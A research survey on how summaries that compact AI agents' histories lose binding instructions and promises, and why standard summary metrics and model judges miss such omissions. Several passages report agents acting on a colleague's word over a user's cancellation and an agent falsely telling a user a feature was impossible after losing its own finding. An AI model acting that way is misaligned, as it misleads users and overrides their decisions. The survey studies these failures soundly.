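| Belief | "Backend exposes a REST API over HTTPS" | Small changes of meaning | 31% |
| Preference | "Use 2-space indentation" | Summarizing or merging | 14% |
| Episodic | "Refactored auth module yesterday" | Complete removal | 13% |

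A person relabelled 200 items that a language model had sorted into the five types. Their labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.45, mainly because they differed on whether snippets of code were procedures or beliefs. Kappa was 0.79 on whether an item was a constraint at all, which matters more for an inventory. Evaluators can therefore trust the list of constraints more than the breakdown by type.

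Salle and colleagues built their taxonomy by reading instructions from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Of the seven categories, feature requirements, technical parameters (exact values such as a port number) and structural conventions (such as the order of sections) mostly describe the product. Process instructions specify how to do the work, scope exclusions limit what the agent may touch, and named sources or tools specify what it must use. Soft preferences cover tone and style. The division is useful because compaction affects instructions about the product very differently from instructions about the agent's conduct. However, a model assigned the categories, using only the text of each instruction.

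No category in any of the three fits all four inbox statements well. The placements below are a judgment based on the published definitions.

| Statement | Wang and colleagues | Zerhoudi and colleagues | Salle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion ban | Action | Constraint | Scope exclusion or process instruction |
| Copying Dana | Action | Constraint, procedure or preference | Process instruction |
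| Newsletters | Action | Constraint for the exception; unclear for the permission | Scope exclusion |
| Invoice list | Excluded | Episodic, if anything | Excluded |

The deletion ban could belong to either of two SWE-chat categories because it both limits what the agent may do and requires it to pause for approval. The instruction to copy Dana is even harder to classify under Zerhoudi and colleagues' scheme. It could be a rule, a step in a procedure or a mild preference, and whether the compactor may reword it depends on the label.

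These schemes handle the invoice promise worst. Wang and colleagues define constraints as instructions from the user, and their tool extracts them only from the user's turns, using the agent's previous message just to work out what phrases like "do that going forward" refer to. Salle and colleagues told their annotating model never to extract a constraint that only the agent had stated, "even if it sounds like sensible engineering practice". This keeps the agent's suggestions from being recorded as the user's rules, but it also excludes the agent's promises. Zerhoudi and colleagues worked mainly from configuration files, in which agents make no promises. In their scheme, the closest type for a past remark is the one a compactor may discard entirely.

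A compactor could therefore omit every promise an agent made and still get a perfect score under two of the three schemes. Yet the default prompt in Anthropic's software kit includes an instruction to record promises made to the user, so at least one developer already considers them worth recording.

Measuring the loss of promises will take care, because agents also fail to keep promises they have not lost. In Wei and colleagues' team chat, without any policy on cancellations, the six models failed in 8 to 64 percent of runs to carry out promises that nobody had cancelled. Some of these failures came from a single task whose request left out the text the assistant was supposed to post. An evaluator would still need to compare results with those from the full history to separate promises lost in compaction from those the agent would have neglected anyway.

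### Facts that work as prohibitions

Zerhoudi and colleagues give the example of a medical agent whose notes include the line "Patient is allergic to penicillin". This line prohibits the agent from prescribing amoxicillin, which is in the penicillin family. But because it is phrased as a statement of fact, a classifier that goes by grammatical form would label it a belief, which the compactor may paraphrase. The inbox session could contain similar facts. For example, "The school announces closures only in its newsletter" is a reason not to unsubscribe, even if the user never says so.

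Such facts are common in text about safety. The researchers used a language model to classify 564 safety sentences from official US drug labels. Of these, 50 percent were declarative, meaning that they stated a fact, and 22 percent were imperative. Of 36 contract clauses, 61 percent were declarative.

To find these statements, they propose a test called SafetyMargin. It asks whether removing an item from the agent's knowledge would make some action unsafe:

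margin(i) = max over a of [P(unsafe | a, K without i) − P(unsafe | a, K)]

K is everything the agent knows, i is the item and a is a possible action. For each action, the test compares the chance that it turns out unsafe with and without the item. The margin is the largest difference across all the actions considered, and an item with a margin above 0.5 counts as a constraint. In an example with invented numbers, treating an infection is unsafe 2 percent of the time when the agent has the allergy note and 80 percent of the time when it doesn't, which gives a margin of 0.78. In practice, a small language model estimates the margin in a single call, without calculating the two probabilities.

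The test of SafetyMargin used 50 safety rules, each written in imperative, conditional, passive and declarative form. When simply asked to classify each item by type, the same small model that SafetyMargin uses recognized every imperative, conditional and passive rule but only 31 of the 50 declarative ones (62 percent). With SafetyMargin, it recognized 45 (90 percent). A search for words like "never" and "must not" found none of the declarative rules.

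With this improvement, recall on the three easier forms fell by 4 to 10 points, and the reported averages imply a drop of about 6 points across them. On these figures, SafetyMargin finds more rules overall once declaratives make up a little under a fifth of them, so it suits drug labels much better than a file of coding rules. Recall also reflects only missed rules, so a test that marked half of an agent's ordinary facts as constraints could score just as well.

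The formula resembles the one for expected harm, but SafetyMargin covers only safety and depends only on the worst action, however unlikely. Forgetting to copy Dana or to send the invoices is not unsafe in any ordinary sense, so the test would probably miss half of the inbox inventory. The test is more useful for finding facts that belong in the inventory than for defining what belongs there.

The definition also has a gap when information is repeated. If the allergy appears twice in the notes, removing either copy alone changes nothing, so each has a margin of zero. Taken literally, the test would let a compactor discard both. An evaluator can avoid this by merging duplicates before applying the test.

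For an item that passes, the annotator can record the implied rule, "do not prescribe penicillins", with the original sentence as its source, and then compare the summary with that rule. "Avoid amoxicillin" would weaken the rule because it leaves out the other penicillins. "Allergic to antibiotics" would be stricter than the original and could keep the patient from getting a safe treatment.

### Revised and expired statements

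The inventory has to distinguish several ways a statement's status can change. A user can revoke or replace an instruction, an agent can fulfil a promise, and a permission can expire, as "you may use my card until Friday" does on Saturday. An unfulfilled promise to deliver something by Friday becomes overdue after Friday, and the agent still owes it. An annotator who treats every date as an expiry date would remove the promised invoice list from the inventory just when the agent had missed the deadline.

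The annotator also has to check who made the change. In one version of Wei and colleagues' experiment, the creditor cancelled a request and a colleague later said to go ahead. Without a policy on cancellations, five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in 67 to 100 percent of runs. The inbox agent faces a similar risk because it reads hundreds of emails from other people. A line like "feel free to delete these" in one of those emails does not satisfy "until I confirm", and a summary that recorded the deletions as approved would be a fabrication.

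Models can act on an earlier version of a statement even when the history contains the latest one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, call this stale binding. They repeatedly reassigned a value in a text and then asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for the current one. In 331 of its 333 wrong answers, the model gave an earlier value of the same variable. Far stronger models also made mistakes when the updates were more complicated. Given logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-build operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly.

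This complicates the use of the full history as a standard. A good summary might improve on the full history by stating only the version now in force, as the researchers' final-state snapshots did. Deciding how much of the past to include is harder. When Guo and colleagues moved a remark about an old preference closer to the question, the small model's rate of outdated answers rose from 15 to 37 percent, even though the remark said the preference was no longer current. GPT-4o made no such mistakes with the remark in either position. These experiments concerned facts and preferences rather than prohibitions, but they suggest that the evaluator's inventory should include each rule's history, while a weaker agent's summary should omit it.

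### A decision nobody had announced

All the statements so far appeared in the conversation. A November 2026 case study in *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a coding agent that lost a decision it had never told anyone about. A simulated user had complained that text copied with the mouse from the Pi coding agent's window came out with stray line breaks and spaces, and wanted an add-on to fix this. The agent found that an add-on could intercept the copied text and clean it. It chose this approach in its reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it replies.

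Compaction happened before the agent had written any of the add-on. The agent then built a workaround and told the user that the mouse selection "has no hook", meaning that an add-on couldn't intercept it. The user objected, and in the next turn the agent rediscovered the solution it had already chosen.

Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before the compaction. With compaction switched off, the agent continued with its original approach in all 15 runs. With Pi's default summary, it did so in 13 of 35. With their own method, which keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible replies word for word and lets the agent search its earlier reasoning, it did so in 24 of 35. When they removed access to the reasoning, the agent still kept to its approach in 40 of 70 runs, so its replies and actions must have contained some trace of the decision. In a repeat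 with GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent kept to its approach in 14 of 20 runs with the version that lacked access to the reasoning, and in none with the default summary. All of those default summaries described the work as a completed investigation that had found no hook.

The researchers registered their main comparisons in advance and used scorers who didn't know which method had produced each result, which matters because one of the methods was theirs. But all the runs start from one decision in one session, so they show that compaction can erase a decision of this kind, not how often it does.

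Whether such a decision belongs in an inventory depends on the definition of a commitment. Under Singh's definition it doesn't qualify, because a commitment needs a creditor, and the user never heard about the plan and couldn't have held the agent to it. Woolford and Suzuki point to another tradition, which treats an intention as a commitment that the agent shouldn't reconsider without a reason. Applying that definition to everything an agent writes in its reasoning would fill the inventory with ideas the agent considered and soon dropped.

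A narrower rule would catch the damage in this case. The user complained about being told that something possible was impossible, and most of the runs that changed course ended with the agent holding the same false belief. The agent needed to keep the finding that an add-on could reach the copied text. The inventory can list that finding as a fact that bears on the user's request, just as the unverified sprinkler certificate bore on the insurer's referral rule. The agent would still be free to choose a different design.

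Finding such facts requires access to the agent's reasoning, which many commercial models expose only in summary or not at all. Pi's default summarizer doesn't receive it either. For those systems, an annotator can list only the decisions that left some trace in the agent's replies or actions.

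## Why standard summary scores miss a lost instruction

Drawing up an inventory of binding statements takes work, and most evaluations of summaries don't include one. Researchers have relied instead on general-purpose scores, many of which they developed between 2004 and 2020 for news articles. A simple argument suggests that these scores will barely register the loss of a critical instruction:

1. The scores reward either overlap with a reference summary (a trusted summary, usually written by a person, that serves as the standard) or the average quality of the whole text.
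2. People who write reference summaries include what seems most important about the subject.
3. A critical instruction is short, and the user usually gives it once.
4. A summary can therefore lose the instruction and keep nearly all of its score.

The older scores are still in use. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends the word-overlap score ROUGE for summaries of reports and logs when the evaluator has good reference examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents ROUGE and the newer, related BERTScore as ways to score generated text. Developers can also check whether an agent still finishes its task after compaction, but the agent can break a rule and still finish.

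### Counting shared words

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004. It measures how many of the reference's words, or short runs of words, also appear in the summary. A run of N words is an n-gram, so ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs. The recall version is:

ROUGE-N = Σ min(count in summary, count in reference) / Σ count in reference

Both sums run over the distinct n-grams in the reference. Taking the smaller count keeps a summary's score from rising when it repeats a word more often than the reference does.

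Suppose the reference for the inbox session is 200 words long and includes the eight-word sentence "Do not delete any email until I confirm". A summary identical to the reference scores 1. Without that sentence it scores 192/200, a loss of 0.04. Any other summary would lose at most this much by dropping the sentence, and less if extra copies of "delete" or "email" elsewhere in the summary still match the reference.

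Many evaluators report F1, which combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of the summary's words that match the reference: F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If a summary matches the reference except for one missing sentence, precision stays at 1, so F1 falls by only about half as much as recall.

| Change to a summary that matched the reference | Recall lost | F1 lost | Likely effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
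| Drop the eight-word ban | 0.04 | 0.02 | Deletes without asking |
| Drop only the word "not" | 0.005 | 0.0025 | May read the ban as permission to delete |
| Reword a 12-word progress note, with no words in common | 0.06 | 0.06 | None |

The harmless rewording lowers F1 three times as much as losing the ban and 24 times as much as losing the word "not". *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) pointed out that adding a few negations to a reference produces a summary with the opposite meaning and a high ROUGE score. ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of words, helps only slightly. Dropping "not" loses two of the reference's 199 pairs, which lowers recall by 0.01.

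Misbinding, or attaching a restriction to the wrong action, can leave a summary's score unchanged. "Delete nothing until I confirm, but send replies freely" and "Send nothing until I confirm, but delete replies freely" contain the same nine words, so ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, gives them the same score. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) confirmed this weakness by shuffling the words in summaries, which left their ROUGE-1 scores unchanged.

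A loss of 0.04 isn't always negligible. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared many news summarizers, including eight that built summaries mainly from the article's own sentences. Seven of those eight had ROUGE-1 scores between 0.397 and 0.414. A compactor that lost an eight-word rule in every summary could fall behind by more than that whole range. But a compactor that harmlessly reworded its progress notes could fall further behind, and the evaluator couldn't tell from the scores which one had lost the rule.

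### Giving credit for similar words

BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, introduced, reduces the penalty for paraphrase. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its context. The method then compares every token in the reference with every token in the summary, keeps the best match for each reference token, and averages the results:

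recall = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

Here |x| is the number of tokens in the reference, xᵢ is the embedding of a reference token, and yⱼ is the embedding of a summary token. The product xᵢ · yⱼ is their similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match.

Matching tokens by similarity preserves most of the credit for a reworded progress note, but it also does so for a missing ban. The metric matches each token in the ban with the most similar token left in the summary, so "delete" matches the same word in "Next: delete the 230 promotional messages". Suppose that each word is one token and that the ban's eight words have an average similarity of 0.8 to their matches. Losing the ban then lowers the score by 8 × 0.2 / 200 = 0.008, a fifth of the loss in ROUGE-1 recall.

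Zhang and colleagues offer two adjustments, neither of which solves the problem. One rescales the scores, which usually fall in a narrow range, to make them easier to read. This doesn't change which summary ranks higher. The other gives more weight to words that appear in few references:

weight of a word = −log(share of references that contain it)

With natural logarithms, a word that appears in half of the references has a weight of 0.69, and one that appears in one in a thousand has a weight of 6.9. "Not", "any" and "until" are among the most common words in English, so they would tend to get less weight than names and technical terms, even though they make the sentence a ban.

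BERTScore can stay high even when far more than a sentence is missing. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a study of models that turn scientific papers into policy briefs, removed sections from a brief until three quarters, half, a quarter and finally only the title remained. The brief's BERTScore against the expert's version hardly changed. The study also found that ROUGE fell sharply when someone rephrased a passage without altering its meaning. An evaluator who switches from ROUGE to BERTScore therefore gets fewer low scores caused only by rewording, but may also get less warning about missing content.

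### Letting reference writers vote

The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, relies on people to compare meanings. Annotators read several reference summaries of the same text and divide them into content units. Each unit is a single piece of information, even if the references word it differently. A unit's weight is the number of references that include it. The score is the total weight of the units in the summary being scored, divided by the highest total possible with that many units.

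Suppose four people summarize the inbox session and their summaries contain five units:

| Content unit | References that include it |
|---|---|
| The goal is to clear the inbox | 4 |
| The agent has sorted 412 messages | 4 |
| A reply to the landlord is ready to send | 3 |
| 230 promotional messages remain | 3 |
| The agent must not delete anything until the user confirms | 1 |

A summary with the first four units gets a perfect score of (4 + 4 + 3 + 3)/14 = 14/14. If the compactor keeps the ban and leaves out the landlord's reply to make room, the score falls to (4 + 4 + 3 + 1)/14 = 12/14, or 0.86. The summary that omits the ban therefore scores 0.14 higher.

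ROUGE has the same flaw when the reference contains no rules. If a 200-word summary matches such a reference word for word, adding the eight-word ban lowers precision to 200/208 and reduces F1 by 0.02. An evaluator who chose compactors by ROUGE would therefore select against those that preserve instructions, which is worse than the original argument suggests.

Both results depend on most reference writers leaving out the ban. This is plausible if they are summarizing what happened, but the evidence about reference summaries comes mostly from other kinds of text. Fabbri and colleagues found that even for news articles, reference summaries can be poor. Experts rated them 3.77 out of 5 for selecting important content, compared with 4.14 for the first three sentences of the article. Some of the references included links and teasers for other stories.

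A reference summary written for one reader can fail another. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper on vaccines, from which a researcher may need the methods and a family doctor may need the advice for patients. An agent's needs are unusual because it is about to act on the summary. A reference writer who understood this might well include the ban, so the assumption about reference writers describes common practice rather than a fixed limit.

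### Rating overall quality

Many evaluators ask people to rate summaries directly. Fabbri and colleagues collected ratings for 16 summarizers on 100 news articles, with three experts and five crowd workers scoring each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- *Coherence:* whether the sentences form an organized whole
- *Consistency:* whether the source supports every statement
- *Fluency:* whether each sentence is well written
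- *Relevance:* whether the summary selects the important content

Only the relevance rating covers missing content, and it depends on what the rater considers important. Raters were also told to penalize excess information, so one who saw the deletion ban as a minor detail could mark down the summary that kept it. Even if a rater noticed the omission and took a point off relevance, a summary with otherwise perfect ratings would still average 4.75.

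Relevance is also hard to rate consistently. The experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.41 at first. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they reviewed their larger disagreements and could see each other's scores, but they still disagreed most about relevance and coherence.

*Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, had even more trouble. Its annotators' agreement on the four ratings was close to zero, so the study kept only coherence and consistency, which were easier to judge. This was sensible, but it removed the only one of the four ratings that could reveal an omission.

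### Why factual consistency can't register an omission

Software can also check consistency by comparing each statement in the summary with the source. Such checks are useful against fabrication, but they can't detect omissions, for a reason that follows from the definition. Let F(T) be the set of facts that a text T states. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, uses this notation to describe when one text follows from another. Applied to a summary, the condition is:

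F(summary) ⊆ F(source)

A summary is consistent if every fact in it is also in the source. Removing a fact from a consistent summary leaves it consistent, so even an empty summary is perfectly consistent. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes the practical difficulty that an omission leaves no passage in the output to inspect.

The invented inbox summary from earlier would pass, because the agent did read 412 messages and draft a reply, and its next planned step was to delete the 230 promotional messages. A weakened rule could also pass, since "be careful with deletions" arguably follows from a ban on deleting without approval.

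Automatic checkers don't match this ideal exactly. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tested six on summaries edited without changing their meaning, and all six scores changed to some extent. A compactor could therefore lose points for rephrasing a statement but none for deleting it.

### What model judges favour

A language model judge can read the whole history, so in principle it could notice that a summary omits a ban. Whether it does depends largely on what the evaluator asks it to do. Several studies from 2026 found that when judges choose the better of two summaries overall, features other than content influence their choice.

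A summary's length can affect how a model judges it. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian and four judges compare the results. The longer summary won 74 percent of the comparisons in which the judge reached a decision. When the researchers made the summarizers keep to a tenth of each article's length, that share fell to 57 percent.

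Some of the preference for longer summaries may be reasonable, because a longer summary can contain more information. But the average gap between winner and loser in the first test was only 13 or 14 words, about the length of a deletion ban plus a few words about progress. The bias could help a summary that added the ban without dropping anything, but it wouldn't help a compactor with a fixed length limit, which has to drop something else to make room.

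With length under control, the order of the summaries mattered more. When the judges had to pick a winner and then saw the same pair in reverse order, they contradicted themselves on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't easily tell which summary is better. They would probably have the same difficulty with two summaries that differ by one short rule. Letting judges declare a tie and having them consider each criterion before deciding reduced the contradictions by 44 to 65 percent. These figures measure how consistent the judges were with themselves, not how often they agreed with people.

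Judges also seem to favour the way models write. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) compared model-written summaries with human-written ones and found that judges chose the model's version more often when the two shared fewer words. All but one of the judges tested showed this pattern. The preference alone doesn't prove bias, since the model's summaries could have been better. It would still be a concern when a judge compares a polished summary with a plain list of rules written by a person.

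*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest counterevidence. It compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The same models judged the summaries, but not their own, and gave a separate rating for each quality. They rated the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while some models matched or slightly beat the human writers on coherence and conciseness. Human raters also rated the human summaries higher for content, and GPT and Claude higher for coherence.

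Judges' preference for fluent writing comes partly from the question they are asked. A single overall rating mixes style with content, and Liu and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier studies found models' summaries as good as people's. Rating style and content separately helps, but an informativeness rating still covers everything in the summary, so a judge could give a high mark to a summary that includes ten useful facts but omits the ban on deletion.

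Cachola and colleagues tested more directly whether scores respond to a single sentence by rebuilding reference summaries one sentence at a time. Ratings from the larger of their two judges, Llama-3.3-70B, tended to rise as the summary became more complete, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.58, but no more than 13 percent of individual additions raised the average rating. The smaller judge, Prometheus-7B, failed the test on every quality. Most ratings also shifted when the researchers made a summary longer or shorter without changing its content. Newer judges may do better, but an evaluator would need to show that a judge responds to a missing rule before relying on its overall rating.

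### When the reference includes the rules

The most obvious remedy is to write better references. If the writers know that an agent will work from the summary, they can include every binding statement, and omitting one can then lower a compactor's score. Suppose all four writers in the Pyramid example included the ban, giving weights of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. The best possible total for four units is now 15, and a summary that omits the ban gets 14, so the omission lowers the score by 0.07, when previously it had no effect.

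This is an improvement, but the ban now counts only as much as the number of messages sorted, so the penalty for omitting it is small even though the loss could be serious. Someone also has to identify the binding statements before writing such a reference, and the evaluator could then just look for each one in the summary.

Searching a summary for the words of each statement wouldn't be enough, even when the evaluator knows exactly which fact to look for, because the summary may word it differently. Karkehabadi and colleagues built 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one included a particular fact, such as a qualification or the reason for a decision, and the other omitted it. They measured how well simple word matching told the two apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Searching for an exact match scored 0.512, and counting how many of the fact's words appeared in the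 summary scored 0.609.

A more serious objection is that standard scores do track omissions. In *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2022) studied summaries of chats, emails, meetings and customer-service exchanges. Even with the pretrained models of the time, at least 70 percent of the summaries omitted something. They calculated an omission rate for each summary and compared it with seven standard scores, including versions of ROUGE and BERTScore. All seven tended to fall as omissions rose, with correlations ranging from −0.23 for the translation score BLEU on emails to −0.57 for ROUGE-1 on customer-service exchanges.

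Those correlations are moderate. Squaring them gives the share of variation in the scores that the omission rate accounts for, which is between 5 and 33 percent. They also depend on how Zou and colleagues defined an omission:

omission rate = important words missing from the summary / important words in the dialogue

The study counted a word as important if it appeared in both the dialogue and the reference. The omission rate therefore counts the reference words that a summary lacks, while ROUGE recall counts those it has, so the two would correlate to some degree whatever the summaries contained. Losing a rule didn't count as an omission if the reference didn't mention it. The study shows that standard scores respond to missing reference content, which supports the case for better references but is little evidence about instructions that the reference leaves out.

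Even a score that correlated perfectly with the omission rate could miss the loss of rare content. Suppose a history contains 50 pieces of information that belong in the summary, one of which is the deletion ban. One compactor loses ten progress details, an omission rate of 20 percent. Another loses eight progress details and the ban, a rate of 18 percent. The score would favour the second compactor, even though it lost the ban. Correlations describe how a score behaves across all the content in a dataset, and almost none of that content is rules.

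Comparisons between systems can hide the loss completely. Fabbri and colleagues ranked summarizers by their average scores and checked whether the rankings matched the experts'. On relevance, the rank correlation was 0.41 for ROUGE-1 and 0.43 for BERTScore F1. If every compactor lost rules at a similar rate, the loss would not change such a ranking, and the best-ranked compactor could still be unsafe to use.

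### Penalizing every missing fact

If standard scores are too tolerant of missing facts, an evaluator could try a score that penalizes all of them. Adeola's November 2026 study shows how this can go wrong. Adeola paired short texts with two new versions each. One version expressed the same facts in different words, and the other kept nearly all the wording but changed a single fact, for example by replacing a magnesium surface with a beryllium one.

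An ordinary embedding model rated the altered copy as closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58 percent of 8,327 test cases. Length explains part of this result, because the faithful rewrites were about five times as long as the originals and the model tended to rate longer rewrites as less similar. After Adeola trained the model to give facts more weight than wording, it rated the faithful rewrite as closer in 29 percent of cases, up from 0.42 percent.

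Adeola then tried both versions of the model on the SummEval news summaries, scoring each summary by its similarity to the article. The training made the score worse at predicting experts' ratings. Its correlation with consistency fell from 0.206 to 0.020, and with relevance from 0.412 to 0.120.

For example, the experts gave one summary of an article about Chelsea football club full marks for consistency, but the summary's similarity score fell from 0.91 to 0.45 after the training, apparently because it left out details from the article. Adeola calls this an "omission penalty". The trained model could also miss serious errors when the names matched. It gave a similarity score of 0.89 to a summary that named the right footballers but made false claims, while the untrained model had given the same summary 0.41.

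The fall in correlation is to be expected, because experts who rate consistency aren't supposed to penalize omissions and this score does. The result also comes from one small model, trained on texts that another model wrote and no one checked by hand. It shows that penalizing every missing fact conflicts with the purpose of a summary, but not that the trained model is bad at detecting missing facts. In the inbox session, nearly all of the penalty would come from leaving out emails the agent has already sorted, so losing the deletion ban would again make almost no difference to the score.

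## Methods built to find missing content

Language models are surprisingly poor at comparing a history with its summary and identifying what is missing. They are usually much better at telling whether a particular item is present, so most methods for finding omissions start from a list of items and look for each one in the summary. The methods differ mainly in where the list comes from, which largely determines whether they would notice that a summary had dropped a ban on deletion.

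### Asking what is missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest version of the task by giving 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted, then asking them to list exactly what was missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. A short computer program could do this perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71 percent, and no model scored above 40 percent on the code changes.

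The three models tested on both tasks were much better at finding added lines than deleted ones. When the researchers inserted stray lines, the models scored about 99.5 percent on the poems and at least 86 percent on the code. When the researchers deleted lines, the models scored 30 to 74 percent on the poems and 29 to 36 percent on the code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in its context. Attention can match an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves it nothing to match. To test this, they put the words "missing line" in each gap, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67 to 83 percent. The result fits the explanation, but the markers also showed the number and location of the gaps, which would have helped in any case. An evaluator can't mark the gaps in a summary without already knowing what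 is missing. Naming an item and asking whether the summary contains it has a similar effect, because it gives the model something to search for.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone looking for one lost sentence.

Those models date from early 2025, and the evidence on newer ones comes from other tasks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs of clinical notes, built so that one note in each pair was sound and the other had a single error. Eight versions of a model judge scored the notes against the transcript of the consultation. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50 percent. Even the four judges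 instructed to look for missing information reached only 54 to 63 percent on omissions.

A model that can't find the real omission may still name others. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, such as synonyms. They proposed about one addition per list even when the list was complete, but when two items were missing, they recovered them only 10 to 15 percent of the time. An evaluator who asked a judge what a summary had lost could easily get a plausible answer that left out the deletion ban.

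Models can overlook an absence even when the question names the missing item. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) showed nine recent models 452 images of objects that lacked an essential part, and asked whether the part was visible. The models recognized that it was missing in 40 to 70 percent of the images, compared with 98 percent for human annotators. A judge working through a checklist could also report an item as present because it would normally be there, though reading a summary is a different task from looking at an image.

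### Checking a list of facts

Checklists for scoring text are much older than today's language models. In 2003, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organizes, began using them to score long answers to questions. An assessor lists the separate facts, or nuggets, that an answer might contain and marks each one "vital" or "okay". A good answer must include the vital nuggets, while the okay ones are acceptable extras. The assessor then looks for each nugget in the answer, however the answer words it, and calculates:

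recall = vital nuggets in the answer / all vital nuggets

Okay nuggets don't affect recall. They only allow the answer to be somewhat longer before it incurs a penalty for length.

Suppose an assessor lists ten vital nuggets for the inbox session, including the deletion ban. A summary that omits only the ban has a recall of 0.9, a clearer signal than word overlap gives. More usefully, the assessor's notes show which nugget is missing. But if the assessor had marked the ban as "okay" instead of "vital", the same summary would have a recall of 1, so the method detects the loss only if someone has already recognized that the ban matters.

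For a TREC evaluation in 2024, researchers automated these steps with a system called AutoNuggetizer. A language model drafts the nuggets, marks them vital or okay, and judges whether an answer supports each one fully, partly or not at all. The automatic scores put systems in much the same order as human assessors' scores did, but the two agreed less on individual questions. The method is therefore better suited to comparing compactors over many sessions than to checking whether a compactor lost a particular rule in one session.

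FineSurE, another method from 2024, applies a checklist to summaries:

completeness = key facts in the summary / all key facts

The key facts normally come from a reference summary, and all count equally. As with the Pyramid method, a summary that leaves out the ban therefore loses no points if the reference also omits it, and only a few if the reference includes it.

Fox and colleagues avoid relying on a reference by drawing the list from the source:

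1. A model extracts the medically important facts from the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A judge decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. A fixed rule uses the answers and the grades to decide whether to flag the note.

This pipeline flagged 25 percent of the notes with an omission and 3 percent of the sound notes. The researchers also tried a single prompt that told the judge to list the facts and then check them one by one. The prompt helped little when the judge had to answer without reasoning first. When the judge could reason first, it flagged 37 percent of the notes with an omission and 6 percent of the sound notes. Both methods did clearly better than the original eight judges, which also had to answer without reasoning first, but they still missed most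 of the omissions.

Fox works at Composo, and the researchers included the judge from their own evaluation service in the comparison. The pipeline also starts by listing facts from the transcript, as the researchers did when they built the test, so the test may favor it. Fox and colleagues offer some evidence against this. A much simpler fact-checking method, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, separated the notes about as well. A physician who didn't know which method had made which judgment sided with the pipeline in all ten disputed cases, but the physician was also a co-author of the paper.

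The simpler method extracted about 62 facts from each consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them. It flagged 99 percent of the sound notes, because no reasonable note includes everything a patient says. A list of binding statements has less of this problem, because a good summary should preserve every statement still in force. A model could extract this list if its prompt asked specifically for instructions and promises. Fox and colleagues' extractor recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations, but a consultation is far shorter than a 100,000-token agent history.

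Both of the better methods failed when a fact had been stated twice and the note lost only one of the statements. This matters less for agents, because the reader can still recover the rule from elsewhere in the summary. A partial trace would be more worrying. If the summary listed "Awaiting confirmation" under next steps but no longer explained what needed confirming, a judge could still mark the ban as present.

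### Weighting omissions by clinical importance

A list of missing facts doesn't show which omissions are serious. Medical researchers have worked on this problem longer than researchers studying agents, because a doctor's note also leaves out most of a conversation and can omit the most important fact.

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to score omissions in summaries of what patients had told their doctors. GPT-4 extracts facts from the conversation and checks which are missing from the summary. It also lists up to ten possible diagnoses and grades each fact by its importance to those diagnoses. The penalty is 1 for omitting a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one, and 0.1 for any other. For a patient with fatigue, the penalty was 1 for omitting low hemoglobin, 0.5 for slightly reduced heart function, and 0.1 for eating two cheeseburgers at McDonald's.

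A second score reflects how easily other facts could replace the missing one. If three facts point to inflammation, losing one does little damage, so each has a uniqueness of 1/3. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only sign of a Listeria infection, its uniqueness is 1, even if the infection is unlikely. Each omitted fact receives the highest of its scores, and the summary's total is:

score = Σ max(importance, uniqueness)

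On average, GPT-4's summaries omitted 3.7 facts, with a total penalty of 2.4. Summaries from Llama 2, an older open model, omitted 9.8 facts, with a penalty of 6.5. Three doctors reviewed 330 facts and agreed with 80 percent of GPT-4's decisions about what was missing and 89 percent of its importance grades. The agreement on importance is probably inflated, because the doctors saw GPT-4's grade already filled in and changed it only if they disagreed. For GPT-4's summaries, neither ROUGE nor BERTScore correlated significantly with the omission scores, which is further evidence against relying on general-purpose scores.

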